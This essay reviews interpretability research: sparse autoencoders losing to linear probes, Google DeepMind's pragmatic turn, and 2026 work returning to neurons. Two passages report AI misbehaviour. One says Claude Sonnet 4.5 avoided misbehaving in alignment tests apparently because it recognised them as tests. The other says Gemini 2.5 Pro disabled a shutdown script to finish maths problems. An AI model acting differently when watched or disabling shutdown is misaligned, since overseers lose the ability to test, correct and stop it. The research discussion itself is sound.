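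The team released GemmaScope, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models, so outsiders could study the models without paying to train their own SAEs. Neuronpedia, a shared website, came to host more than five terabytes of activations and explanations, including releases from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. SAEBench supplied common tests, and in January 2025 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups published a joint list of open problems. Many papers reported a new kind of SAE that reconstructed a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features. This was much closer to Kuhn's normal science than most alignment research, since rival companies worked on the same puzzle and scored the solutions in the same way.

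But nobody had a list of the true concepts inside a language model to compare with an SAE's list, so a better score did not show that the SAE had found them. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) also estimates that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a leading SAE's copy usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers had reported the increase in prediction error on a linear scale, which hides how serious the damage is. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the error takes far more computing power as the error falls.

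### Losing to simple baselines

Several groups then asked whether SAEs helped with tasks that people cared about for other reasons. They usually compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in conditions expected to favour them, including scarce data and wrong labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the SAEs did not consistently beat simpler methods. Although the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", they repeatedly found promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Newer SAEs reproduced model activations more accurately without a matching improvement on practical tasks, so this accuracy, the field's main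 score, was a poor guide to usefulness.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE directions to do well on the new examples, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

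| Method | Training examples | New kinds of example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE direction | Poor fit | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 SAE directions | Good fit | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the SAE was discarding relevant information.

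SAEs did succeed in revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the study's training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which may also have helped the linear probe. A more basic defence of SAEs is that harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, so an SAE could work as intended and still lose to a probe that combines many concepts. Smith and colleagues accepted this possibility but thought the result still counted against using SAEs for such tasks.

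SAEs and other interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent responses. Explanations of trained networks may still be true, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence unless researchers compare it with what they would find in a random network.

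### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues said their own result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups had found similar problems when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. Neel Nanda, a team member and a founding figure in the field, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead.

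In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and chose problems that seemed important for the safety of future AI. For each problem they wanted a proxy task, a measurable task on current models where success would be evidence of progress. They also advised researchers to try the simplest methods first and to review exploratory projects after about two weeks. Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability in 2025.

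Their main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0 per cent of certain alignment tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8 per cent. Directions from SAEs did not work better than those found by simpler methods. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though they did not think it had.

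Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, they read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. The model always complied once they specified that shutdown came first.

One commenter on the essay objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will miss such discoveries. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argued that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement. Nanda and colleagues agreed that some people should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. They wanted reverse-engineering to be "one bet among many, not the dominant paradigm". Their case for diversifying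 is reasonable if the dominant method has just failed several tests.

The same essay contains much of the case for continuing to use SAEs. A linear probe can look only for what researchers have already thought of and labelled, whereas SAEs have found things nobody specified, such as signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person. SAEs also helped researchers find a goal that colleagues deliberately hid in a model. Smith and colleagues added that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better engineering could fix. Some of that engineering has continued, and in June 2026 Anthropic described SAEs that summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of producing a separate list for every word or part of a word.

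### The return to neurons

The disappointing tests were of SAEs, and superposition could be real even if SAEs were bad at undoing it. But in 2026 researchers began to question superposition as well. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations in terms of neurons could be as sparse as those in terms of SAE directions. About 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour.

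In October, Nick Cammarata (2026) argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a group of neurons in Inception v1 where a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog detectors. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car in a hidden combination for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, and knows of no other published example with the right structure.

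Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in Inception v1 mainly on flaws in its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a version with later design improvements and the same size and training data. Other neurons seem to have unrelated jobs, but each new job extends an earlier one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

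Language models are the more important case. Many of their neurons can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and researchers did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

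The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, the tools and the standard of interpretability all changed between them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what someone counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Short written descriptions of neurons also let another model distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is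 an easy test, because even a rough description may be enough to rule out random text. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledged that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Within three weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) had applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest had 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear job, so many together might be far too complicated for a person to follow. The result therefore weakens the hopeful conclusion more than it weakens the 90 per cent estimate, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

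Support also came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They interpreted those additions with the Jacobian lens, a technique that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

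This figure is often compatible with the old observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron adds the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same each time, though someone who looked only at the inputs would call it polysemantic. The figure does not confirm Cammarata's estimate, since a neuron could add one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another without ever adding both at once.

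### What remains of the shared assumptions

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests each side may be right about a different part of the network. Neurons read from and add to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the stream, because many concepts have to share limited space, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, so they could still be useful even if most neurons are free of superposition.

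The linear representation hypothesis has also been disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt added it. In another experiment, two directions each produced one behaviour separately, but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. These results contradict both of Olah's rules. A defender could reply that Hewitt deliberately searched for these directions and that the model may never use them itself. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined which directions are natural, but accepts that some may still behave linearly. The experiments rule out linearity as a general law, but linear probes remain useful wherever tests show that they work.

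SAE research had not yet met Kuhn's condition that a mature field's predictions succeed consistently, so calling this a paradigm in crisis would be an exaggeration. Supporters had predicted that SAEs would make classifiers more reliable on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. In an ordinary case of correction by evidence, a team that had spent much of 2024 on SAEs tested them against a simple alternative, published the unwelcome result and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Neither Pearson in genetics nor the two camps in the obesity dispute changed course so readily.

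But ordinary correction does not explain why so many researchers had treated the foundations as settled. Nanda and colleagues felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether SAEs could do what they hoped, and had instead been improving the SAEs' reconstructions. Masterman's worry about fashionable techniques applies here. "Premature paradigm" is therefore the best description, particularly if Cammarata is right that the field generalised from a single misread example. If Linsefors is right, the theory was partly sound and researchers mainly trusted the tool too soon.

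Much of the earlier work has survived the dispute. On 9 November 2026 Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that its website, which was built up around SAEs, had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so researchers can study SAEs and neurons in the same place. The two approaches have not become separate schools either, since Anthropic's fellows worked on new SAEs in June and on neurons in November.

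The return to neurons could repeat the earlier mistake if researchers again accept readable descriptions as proof of understanding. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had yet seen, and a description that works on ordinary text may not help with that. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap did compare neurons with simpler and trained alternatives from the start. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of baseline that had beaten SAEs.
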